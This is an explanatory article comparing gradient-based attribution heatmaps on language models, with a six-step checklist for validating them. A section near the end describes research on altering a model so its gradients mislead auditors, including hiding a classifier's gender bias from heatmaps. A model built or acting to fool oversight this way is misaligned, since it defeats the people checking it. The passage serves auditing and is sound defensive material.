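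The test doesn't obviously favour either score by definition, because a planted token that decides the label should both contribute heavily to the output and make the output sensitive to it. In the main test, the original label agreed with the planted one about half the time, so removing the token might not have changed the model's answer. But the results were very similar on texts where the planted label always contradicted the original.

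The ordered pair may be an exception. If the model treats the later "#1" as weak evidence for label 1, outweighed by the earlier "#0", then its correct signed score is negative. Gradient-times-input would rank "#1" near the bottom and lose half its precision, while gradient-L2 would be unaffected. This can't explain the single-token results on BERT, where gradient-times-input performed just as poorly.

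The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so the models learned their embeddings only from this training, and the embeddings may have had unusual lengths. That could have affected gradient-times-input, which depends on embedding length. The LSTM results suggest that this was not a serious problem in general, but it could have affected BERT differently. Each result also comes from a single training run.

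### Why other early studies gave different advice

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) recommended gradient-based methods as a group, which did best overall in its comparison across three tasks and three kinds of network (BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network). In the planted-token tests on BERT, however, gradient-L2 came first and gradient-times-input was among the worst. LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, ranked between them, with precision from 0.59 to 1.00 when it used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

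Much of the disagreement comes from what Atanasova and colleagues measured. One of their measures was how well the top-scoring words matched the words that people had marked as the reasons for a label. A heatmap that correctly highlighted "#0" would score lower on this measure, because no annotator would mark that token. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a good match doesn't necessarily mean that the scores explain the model. They include the measure because heatmaps that match people's reasons should be easier to understand.

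Later evidence suggests that checking whether a heatmap matches the tokens people choose is a poor substitute for testing the model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A heatmap's overlap with human choices had almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) with how well its top tokens preserved the model's prediction.

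Atanasova and colleagues also replaced the top-scoring words with mask tokens, 10% at a time, and measured how much performance fell. They also tested whether the scores predicted the model's confidence, and whether similar internal activations went with similar heatmaps. The last test uses average activations as a rough approximation of the model's reasoning, since two networks can rely on the same words and have quite different activations.

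They tried two reductions for each gradient method, the mean and the L2 norm. For input times gradient, the mean gives the same token ranking as the dot product, and the L2 norm is the unsigned variant.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found nearly the opposite of the BERT result. In a preliminary study, a vector norm did much worse than the dot product, and they used the dot product from then on. In their test, they gave a language model the start of a sentence and replaced its output layer with one that only predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the model chose plural, the heatmap passed if the highest-scoring plural noun beat the highest-scoring singular one.

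This test depends heavily on sign. In "the consultant that loves the parents", changing either noun could alter the prediction, so gradient-L2 may be high on both. Gradient-times-input can give the supporting noun a positive score and the distracting noun a negative one. But gradient norms did far better than gradient-times-input in the later verb test on BERT and GPT-2, where the subject only had to rank near the top.

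Even with this advantage, the dot product was unreliable. On a Transformer language model, it passed for 55% of newspaper sentences, when random scores would pass for about 54%. On invented sentences about the gender of a pronoun, it passed for 78%. SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradient over 30 copies of the input with a little random noise added, raised these figures to 84% and 99%. The gradient at the exact input was apparently noisy, and averaging over nearby points removed much of that noise.

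In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) question the idea, common to most of these studies, that sensitivity and importance are the same. Their experiments showed that gradients don't necessarily find the features that matter to a prediction. Sensitivity and importance, then, happen to coincide for the planted tokens in BERT. The LSTM results show that a model can rely completely on two tokens while its gradients are large at only one.

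### Decoders

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests heatmaps on models that generate text by planting a clue in the prompt. In one task, the model sees ten solved examples. All but one, such as "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The remaining example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to "i". Each example's score is the sum of its token scores, and a good heatmap should give the "vvv" example the highest or second-highest score.

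They tested six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They first trained the models on each task so that the models could use the clue, and left out every question that a model got wrong. They used a contrastive target, with the answer under the other rule as the foil. The L1 gradient norm often did better than more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients. They also tested gradient-times-input, computed as a true dot product.

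No method worked reliably across tasks and models. Some often failed even when the model only had to repeat a number that the prompt had paired with a letter. Gradient-based methods generally got worse as the models got larger, so they may be less reliable on today's much larger models. Erasing one example at a time did best overall, but Ye and colleagues treat this mostly as a check on the design, because the task has no definite answer once the decisive example is gone.

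Liu and colleagues proposed the Jacobian Scopes for decoders in January 2026. Write y for a decoder's final vector and W for the matrix that turns it into logits. The Jacobian J_i is a table of slopes that records how each coordinate of y reacts to each coordinate of token i's embedding. The user picks a direction v for the final vector, and the token's score is:

score of token i = ‖vᵀJ_i‖

This is the largest first-order change in y along v per unit of change in the token's embedding. One backward pass from v · y gives the scores for all the tokens. The three Scopes differ only in their choice of v:

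| Method | Direction v | What the score measures sensitivity of |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row of W | The target token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change in y alters the next-token probabilities most | The whole distribution over next tokens |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The length of y, which controls how sharply the probabilities peak |

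Semantic Scope is the gradient-L2 score for the target logit, because v · y is that logit. Fisher Scope's direction is the eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W with the largest eigenvalue, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. It suits cases such as translation, where several next words may be equally good. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting series of numbers, where the probabilities usually form a peak over neighbouring values.

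They tested the Scopes on 1,000 German-to-English translations and 1,000 story passages from LAMBADA, where the last word is predictable only from the whole passage. They replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting changes in the correct token's log-probability into one figure. A more negative figure means the removed tokens mattered more.

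| Model | Stories: gradient-L2 | Stories: input times gradient | Stories: Fisher Scope | Translation: gradient-L2 | Translation: input times gradient | Translation: Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.30 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.06 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −1.16 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.68 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −1.24 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
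| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.01 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.64 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −1.30 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.78 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.06 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

Removing random tokens gave figures between −0.18 and −0.42, so all three methods find tokens that matter. Gradient-L2 beat input times gradient in six of the twelve comparisons and lost the other six. It was ahead on both Llama models and behind on both Qwen models, and on Gemma it was ahead for stories but behind for translation. Most of the gaps are small, and on Llama they are one to four times the standard error of 0.01.

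However, the "input times gradient" in this table is not the dot product. The paper's appendix defines it as the L2 norm of the coordinate products, which has no sign. If large slopes don't tend to fall on large embedding coordinates, this norm is approximately:

‖g_i‖ ‖x_i‖ / √d

That is the gradient-L2 score times the embedding's length, divided by a constant. The near tie is unsurprising, since the two scores differ mainly in whether long embeddings get extra weight. The extra weight seems to help on Qwen and hurt slightly on Llama. The experiment provides no evidence about signed gradient-times-input.

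Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compared input times gradient with five other methods on six models and seven prompts. One of the five was their own, which scores a prompt token by how much more likely the response is with that token than with the token unknown:

A_i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

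The lower probability is an average over every vocabulary token that could fill that position, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. This defines contribution relative to plausible alternatives, so it needs no zero vector, but it requires a calculation for every vocabulary entry at every position. In most cases, this method did better than the others or about as well. The comparison didn't include the plain gradient, so it doesn't show which of the two heatmaps is better. The paper also describes input times gradient only as a coordinate-by-coordinate product, so it is unclear whether the scores kept their signs.

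### How a removal test can pick the winner

Gradient-times-input estimates the effect of replacing a token with a zero vector. In a linear model, no other ranking can do better on a test that removes tokens this way. Gradient-L2 has no such guarantee, as the three-token linear model showed. Liu and colleagues' good results with gradient-L2 on a test that measures contribution are therefore an empirical finding about these decoders.

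The test also favours signed scores in principle. It scores a map higher when removing the tokens it ranks highly lowers the target's log-probability. Removing a token that opposes the target raises the log-probability, and an unsigned map may rank such a token at the top. If the dot product still did worse than gradient-L2 on this test, that would be strong evidence against it, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

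A large fall in log-probability doesn't show that the removed tokens supported the target in particular. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope never use the target token, yet they were often the best methods in the results table. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens with the most influence on the whole distribution also drive each specific prediction. But the results are just as compatible with the simpler explanation that removing any token the model depends on disrupts its output and makes most confident predictions less likely. An attention sink at the start of the text could be such a token even if its meaning is irrelevant. Measuring the change in a contrastive target would help separate the two explanations.

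Other methods have also been evaluated with tests that favor them. Shilpika and colleagues use a deletion test that replaces a prompt's top-ranked tokens and measures how much the response's probability falls, which is close to what their own score calculates.

How highly a test rates a heatmap can depend on the size of the heatmap's scores as well as their order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in tests that treat each score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of random trials and gets a zero vector in the rest. The test rates the heatmap highly if the model's output stays close to the original. A heatmap with larger scores keeps more of the text, so it can do well without identifying the right tokens.

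On long film reviews with Llama, random scores got 0.132 on this test, compared with 0.087 for the plain gradient and 0.086 for input times gradient. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while the plain gradient kept 21 and input times gradient kept 19.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores in each map to a power chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 average about 0.34. Taking their square roots gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%, along with a reverse version that removes high-scoring tokens, where a large change in the output counts in the map's favor.

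With this correction, the two gradient methods scored almost the same on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Averaged over five datasets, input times gradient scored 0.504 and the plain gradient 0.500 on one model, and both scored 0.467 on the other. Random scores got 0.427 and 0.365. In the reverse version, both gradient methods scored 0.878 on one model, above the random score of 0.779. On the other, they scored 0.493 and 0.490, slightly below random (0.499). Because a probability can't be negative, these tests can't use a signed map as it is, so the tie is again weak evidence about the dot product.

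What replaces the removed tokens can even reverse a ranking. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset. They then measured how much of the predicted label's score, above its score on an empty input, the kept tokens preserved. For example, if the label scores 0.78 on the full sentence, 0.50 on an empty input and 0.72 on the kept tokens, the kept tokens preserve 0.22 of a possible 0.28, or 79%. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size and reported the win rate, which is how often the heatmap's tokens preserved more than a random set.

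On the sentence-pair task with Llama-3.2 3B, the attention-weight map had a win rate of 86.4% when tokens were deleted, compared with 83.7% for the gradient map. When tokens were replaced instead, using the same heatmaps, the gradient map's win rate was nearly unchanged at 83.4%, but the attention map's fell to 42.6%, which is worse than chance. Across all 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets, switching from deletion to replacement moved the attention map across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in five cases.

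Comparing with random tokens also shows that some gradient maps are weak. With deletion, the gradient map's win rate was below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations. In a review that Llama 3.1 8B classified as positive, the map ranked "a" highest, above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". But the gradient map for the same model had a win rate of 97.2% on the sentence pairs.

Some of the failures may be due more to the model than to the map. GPT-2's gradient map had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% on the sentence pairs under three different wordings of the instructions, but GPT-2 was right only 31–34% of the time on this three-way choice, which is about chance. A model that is guessing may not rely on any particular words in the text.

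This test also alters 80% of the text at once, which is far from the small changes that gradients describe. It measures whether the top tokens are enough on their own, so two tokens that decided the answer could still fail it if the model needs to read them in context. Basu and Chakraborty don't test gradient-times-input, so their results can't rank it against gradient-L2.

### What survives these objections

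The result for planted tokens in BERT is the most reliable of these findings. The test uses only the order of the scores, so their average size can't affect it. It removes no tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of replacement, and it doesn't rely on human judgments of which words should matter. A developer looking for a word or pair of words that decides a BERT classifier's label therefore has good reason to start with gradient-L2.

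The LSTM results are just as free of these problems, and they show that gradient-L2 is not the better choice for every model. They also show that the type of model matters more than its task, since both models learned the same rules from the same texts.

The two methods are harder to compare on decoders because most of the comparisons don't include the dot product. Ye and colleagues included it and found that the gradient norm often did better, although neither was reliable. In the earlier verb test, the norm did better on GPT-2 and the dot product did better on Llama.

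In the zero-vector tests on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, gradient-L2 and the unsigned product norm found tokens that mattered far more than random ones. The better of the two methods varied by model family, so the tests give no general reason to prefer either. None of these results supports choosing the ordinary dot product just to find the most important tokens in a decoder. Its advantage is the sign, which a norm can't provide, but tests that discard the sign don't measure whether it is correct.

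## Checking a heatmap before relying on it

Neither score is better for every model, so a developer has to test the heatmap for each particular prompt. The six steps below do this without retraining the model. They all use the same example, which is invented, as are its numbers. A small decoder continues "The nurse was late because" with "she", and the developer wants to know whether the word "nurse" made it choose "she" rather than "he".

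### 1. Write down the question

The question is about a choice between two words, so the target score s is contrastive: the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". It is 1.8, which makes "she" about six times as likely as "he". What "nurse" adds to this preference is a matter of contribution, so gradient-times-input is the natural score. For comparison, the developer draws both maps:

| Token | Gradient-L2 | Gradient-times-input |
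|---|---|---|
| The | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| nurse | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| was | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| late | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| because | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer who looked only at the gradient-L2 map might conclude that the choice depends mainly on "The". The gradient-times-input map alone might lead them to conclude that "late" is the main reason for "she" and that "nurse" slightly favours "he", which would seem to rule out a stereotype about nurses.

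The disagreement doesn't mean that either map is faulty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, advise anyone comparing two methods to check first that both explain the same output in the same units, then that they share a baseline, and finally how accurate each calculation is. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is worth reporting. These two maps can't pass the baseline check, because gradient-L2 has no baseline. Writing down the question first at least stops the developer from picking whichever map confirms a suspicion.

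### 2. Confirm the gradient numerically

A small step in the embedding shows whether the software computed the intended score. For gradient-L2, let u_i be the gradient of token i divided by its own length. Move the embedding a distance ε along u_i, then the same distance the other way, and compare the two target scores:

‖g_i‖ ≈ (s(x_i + εu_i) − s(x_i − εu_i)) / 2ε

For gradient-times-input, make the embedding slightly longer and then slightly shorter:

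g_i · x_i ≈ (s((1 + ε)x_i) − s((1 − ε)x_i)) / 2ε

All the other tokens stay as they are. In the nurse prompt, with ε = 0.01, moving the embedding of "The" forward and then backward gives target scores of 1.834 and 1.766. The difference of 0.068 divided by 0.02 is 3.4, which matches the map. Lengthening the embedding of "nurse" by 1% gives 1.797 and shortening it by 1% gives 1.803. The difference of −0.006 divided by 0.02 is −0.3, which also matches.

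If the numbers have the right size but the wrong sign, the code probably computes attributions for a loss. If they don't match at all, the code may have taken a norm where the developer expected a dot product, or used the embedding from a different point in the model, such as after BERT's first normalisation. Repaired methods such as AttnLRP should fail this test because they deliberately change the backward pass.

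The test needs 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the representable values near 12 are about 0.06 apart, so the rounding step for a logit of that size is nearly as large as the difference measured for "The". Trying two or three step sizes also helps. If the result depends heavily on the step size, the slope of the model's output changes quickly near this input and won't predict much.

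### 3. Replace tokens and run the model again

The next step is to replace the top tokens from each map, and the most negative ones from the signed map, with words that would be plausible in the same place. Some tokens chosen at random should be replaced too, for comparison. If replacing those changes the output just as much, the tokens highlighted by the map aren't especially influential. For a long prompt, testing ten top tokens and ten random ones with three replacements each would take 60 runs.

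The text should still read normally after tokens are replaced. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared ways of altering text to test attribution methods on text-generating models. Results were strongly consistent across different programs for generating plausible alternatives, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. Bau Lab's course calls ablation the "ground truth" for checking a map, but also warns that it leaves unnatural gaps. A rerun shows only the effect of the particular change the developer made.

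The nurse prompt is short enough to replace every word. The predicted changes come from the token-swap estimate, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings.

| Replacement | Predicted change in s | Actual change in s |
|---|---|---|
| The → A | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The → This | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| nurse → pilot | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| nurse → clerk | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| was → came | 0.1 | 0.1 |
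| late → absent | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| late → early | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| because → since | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The job matters far more than anything else. With "pilot", s falls to −1.2, and "he" becomes about three times as likely as "she". Both conclusions from step 1 were wrong.

The gradient-L2 score for "The" was still correct, as step 2 confirmed. The model is very sensitive to some direction at that position, but neither of the other words lies in that direction. The gradient-times-input score for "nurse" estimates the effect of replacing the word with a zero vector, which doesn't represent a job, so the score is of little use for predicting the effect of swapping in "pilot" or "clerk". The swap estimate did better. It was largest for the two job swaps and had the right sign for both, but it predicted only about a third of their actual effect.

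If the prompt had also mentioned "her patients", the developer would have to change both together, because either could support "she" without the other.

### 4. Change the target and the wording

The developer can measure a second target to check whether the finding depends on the chosen alternative. Suppose this target is the difference between "she" and "they" instead of "she" and "he", and replacing "nurse" with "pilot" lowers it by 1.6. The job then affects more than the choice between "she" and "he".

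A paraphrase tests whether the map's pattern holds beyond one sentence. For "The nurse missed work because", s is 1.6, and replacing "nurse" with "pilot" lowers it to −1.1, so the main result holds. But the gradient-times-input score for "nurse" changes from −0.3 to 0.5, so the developer should ignore the sign of that score in both maps.

The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial has a real example of this instability. The developer of the restaurant prompt adds two principles about how Gemma should write its advice, first near the top of the prompt and then after the solved examples. Moving the principles changes the heatmap's pattern dramatically, but Gemma's recommendation stays much the same. A developer who saw only one of the two heatmaps could easily draw too strong a conclusion from it.

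Bau Lab also recommends checking that the map changes when the target label changes. This check is useful for signed scores, but a gradient-L2 map can fail it even when nothing is wrong. In a two-label classifier, the gradient-L2 maps for the two labels' log-probabilities are identical after scaling.

### 5. Compare with randomised weights

A heatmap that looks the same for a trained model and an untrained one can't show what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the heatmap at each stage.

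The plain gradient passed, since its maps changed substantially. The results for gradient-times-input were mixed. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues explain that the image dominates the product. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the bright pixels shows through. They found the same when they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and the shape of a handwritten digit was still clear in their gradient-times-input maps. (Bau Lab's notes list integrated gradients as passing these tests, but it had the same mixed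 results.)

The input is less likely to be visible in a text heatmap than in an image heatmap, because software usually sums the products over each token's coordinates. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On an image, the multiplied version stayed about twice as similar to the original map as the other. In a BERT model that classified film reviews, both versions lost their resemblance to the original once the top layer was random, with a median cosine similarity near zero. They think that positive and negative products cancel in the sum. The text experiment was small and did not include gradient-times-input, but the same reasoning should apply to that method.

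Cancellation still leaves some trace of the input. The dot product depends on embedding length, so rare words could still have strong colours in random models, with signs that vary from one model to the next. A developer should therefore compare absolute scores as well as signed ones.

A failed test also needs investigation. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), which used wine data and images, reports that gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients scores still had correlations of around 0.5 with the original scores after the whole network was randomised. Scores based on removing inputs passed the test. But *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, such as the choice of task or processing that discards the signs.

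Bau Lab's example code for this test is too lenient. It draws maps for a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights, and passes them unless their values are almost exactly equal, so two maps that rank the tokens identically could pass. Rank correlation is a better measure. Both maps must be computed for the same target token, even though the random model wouldn't have predicted it. One short prompt isn't enough, because two random orderings of five tokens have more than a 20% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

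Suppose the developer of the nurse prompt runs the test on 50 prompts and finds average correlations near zero for both scores. Both maps pass, even though both were misleading. The test shows only that the maps depend on the trained weights, and training can also produce a strong colour on "The".

### 6. State only what the tests support

For the nurse prompt, the developer can say that replacing "nurse" with "pilot" changed the model's preference from "she" to "he" in two sentences, and that no other replacement in the first sentence had a comparable effect. A claim about how the model treats jobs in general would require testing many more jobs and sentences. The evidence for the narrower claim comes from the replacements, so a report shouldn't present the heatmaps as evidence for it.

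Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Some items, such as the number of integration steps, don't apply to a single gradient. The rest would fit in a few lines here: the model and prompt, the "she" minus "he" target, one dot product per token with no merging or rescaling, a zero-vector baseline, the randomisation result, the replacement results, how far the map changed under a paraphrase, and any known weaknesses. They also ask for the display settings, because the same scores can produce very different pictures.

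### The restaurant prompt and the snack booth

In the LIT team's restaurant prompt, a heatmap helped the developer find the faulty onion-soup example. Correcting that example fixed Gemma's advice, but the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial notes that the heatmap after the correction "looks largely the same as before".

The corrected answer is still good evidence that the faulty line mattered. An unchanged map doesn't contradict this, because the advice can be just as sensitive to a correct example as to a faulty one. But the map can't confirm that the repair worked, because it looks the same for the faulty and corrected prompts.

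The tutorial doesn't establish why the repair worked. All three solved examples in the faulty prompt recommended the dish, so the correction both made the soup example consistent and gave Gemma its first example of advice against a dish. To tell which change mattered, the developer could leave the soup example faulty and change the recommendation for the bread or the macaron to "Avoid". If Gemma then also advised against the quiche, having a negative example would be enough. The developer should also try the corrected prompt on a dish the diner can eat, in case Gemma now says "Avoid" too often.

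The soup example comes first in the tutorial's prompt and second in the prompt in Tenney and colleagues' paper, and both accounts describe a strong colour on its analysis line. This is a small piece of evidence that the colour wasn't just due to the example's position. The two prompts count as separate tests only if the team ran both.

The tutorial's arithmetic example shows that a map focused on the right numbers doesn't guarantee a right answer. Gemma had to subtract $105 in costs from $1,000 in sales, and it still got the answer wrong after the developer sharpened the map by deleting the calculator annotations. The map for the correct answer looked much like the map for the wrong one, as did the maps from a larger and a smaller Gemma model, both of which got the answer wrong.

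A heatmap can show that the answer is sensitive to 1,000 and 105, but not whether the model subtracts them correctly. Changing the numbers is a better test. If the costs rise from $105 to $115 throughout the prompt, a model that subtracts correctly will lower its answer by exactly $10. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the right answer ($895) and Gemma's original answer ($995) differ only in the first digit, so the developer could also use a contrastive target to explain only why Gemma chose 9 over 8.

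### When someone else trained the model

All of this assumes that nobody designed the model to mislead the person checking it. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer can give a model misleading gradients while barely changing its predictions. They altered a BERT sentiment classifier so that its gradients highlighted common words such as "the" and "of". The share of sentences in which such a word had the highest absolute gradient-times-input score rose from 13.9% to 97.2%, while accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 92.2%.

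They also hid the gender bias of a classifier that labelled biographies as belonging to a surgeon or a physician. They had chosen its training data to encourage it to rely on gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average token before the alteration and 56% below it afterwards, so someone checking the map for gender bias would have found little reason for concern.

Steps 2 and 5 are unlikely to catch this. The misleading gradients are real slopes of the altered model, so they pass the numerical check. They also depend on the model's weights, so the map changes when the weights are randomized. Replacing words is more likely to reveal the problem, because the common words would have high scores but little effect on the label.

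An auditor should choose those replacements without using the gradient, because the alteration also misdirected a gradient-based search for influential swaps. For the biographies, the auditor would swap "he" and "she" throughout and count how many labels change, regardless of what the heatmap shows.

Integrated gradients was affected less. On the altered sentiment classifier, it ranked common words top no more often than before, though a stronger version of the alteration raised the share from 10% to 47%. Wang and colleagues expect misleading gradients not to affect methods that only query the model, such as LIME. Other researchers have fooled LIME by different means, and it is unclear whether one model could fool every method at once. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between gradient-L2 and gradient-times-input is weak reassurance,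 because both come from the same backward pass.

### Warning patterns

In a decoder, the first token often has a strong colour even if it is only "The", probably because it is an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to how attention works in decoders. Every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so during training the first token comes to receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), these attention sinks make a model less sensitive to changes in individual tokens, and they get stronger in larger models and with training on longer texts. In a heatmap of Llama forecasting a random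 series of numbers, early tokens have raised scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a sink.

A strong colour on the first word may come from the word's position or from its meaning, as with "Don't". To check, the developer can put a neutral sentence in front of the prompt. If the strong colour moves to the new first token, position is the cause, and if it stays on the old word, the word itself probably matters. Some models add an invisible marker at the start of the text. A tool that hides this marker but includes it when scaling the colours can make the whole visible prompt look pale.

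When all the gradient-times-input scores are close to zero, the gradient-L2 scores help identify the cause. If the gradient-L2 scores are of normal size, the likely cause is a normalisation layer directly after the embeddings, as in BERT. If they are also close to zero, the target has probably flattened out. Switching the target from a log-probability to a difference of logits shows whether softmax caused the flattening. If the scores stay small, the flattening is inside the network, and only replacing tokens can show which ones matter.

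| Pattern | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colour on the first token | Attention sink | Put a neutral sentence in front |
| Gradient-times-input near zero, gradient-L2 normal | Normalisation right after the embeddings | Find out which vectors the software uses |
| Both scores near zero | Probability near 1, or saturation inside the model | Explain a difference of logits, then replace tokens |
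| All signs reversed | The target is a loss | Replace a strongly positive token and see whether the answer becomes more likely |
| Same map for very different answers | The target includes what the answers have in common | Use a contrastive target |
| Strong colours on rare words everywhere | Long embeddings | Compare with gradient-L2 and with random weights |
| Longest sentences always strongest | The tool adds up token scores | Divide by the number of tokens |
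| Strong colour, but replacements change nothing | No real word lies in the sensitive direction, or another token carries the same information | Try more varied words, then replace related tokens together |
| Signs change under a paraphrase | Large positive and negative products nearly cancel | Ignore the sign and rely on replacements |
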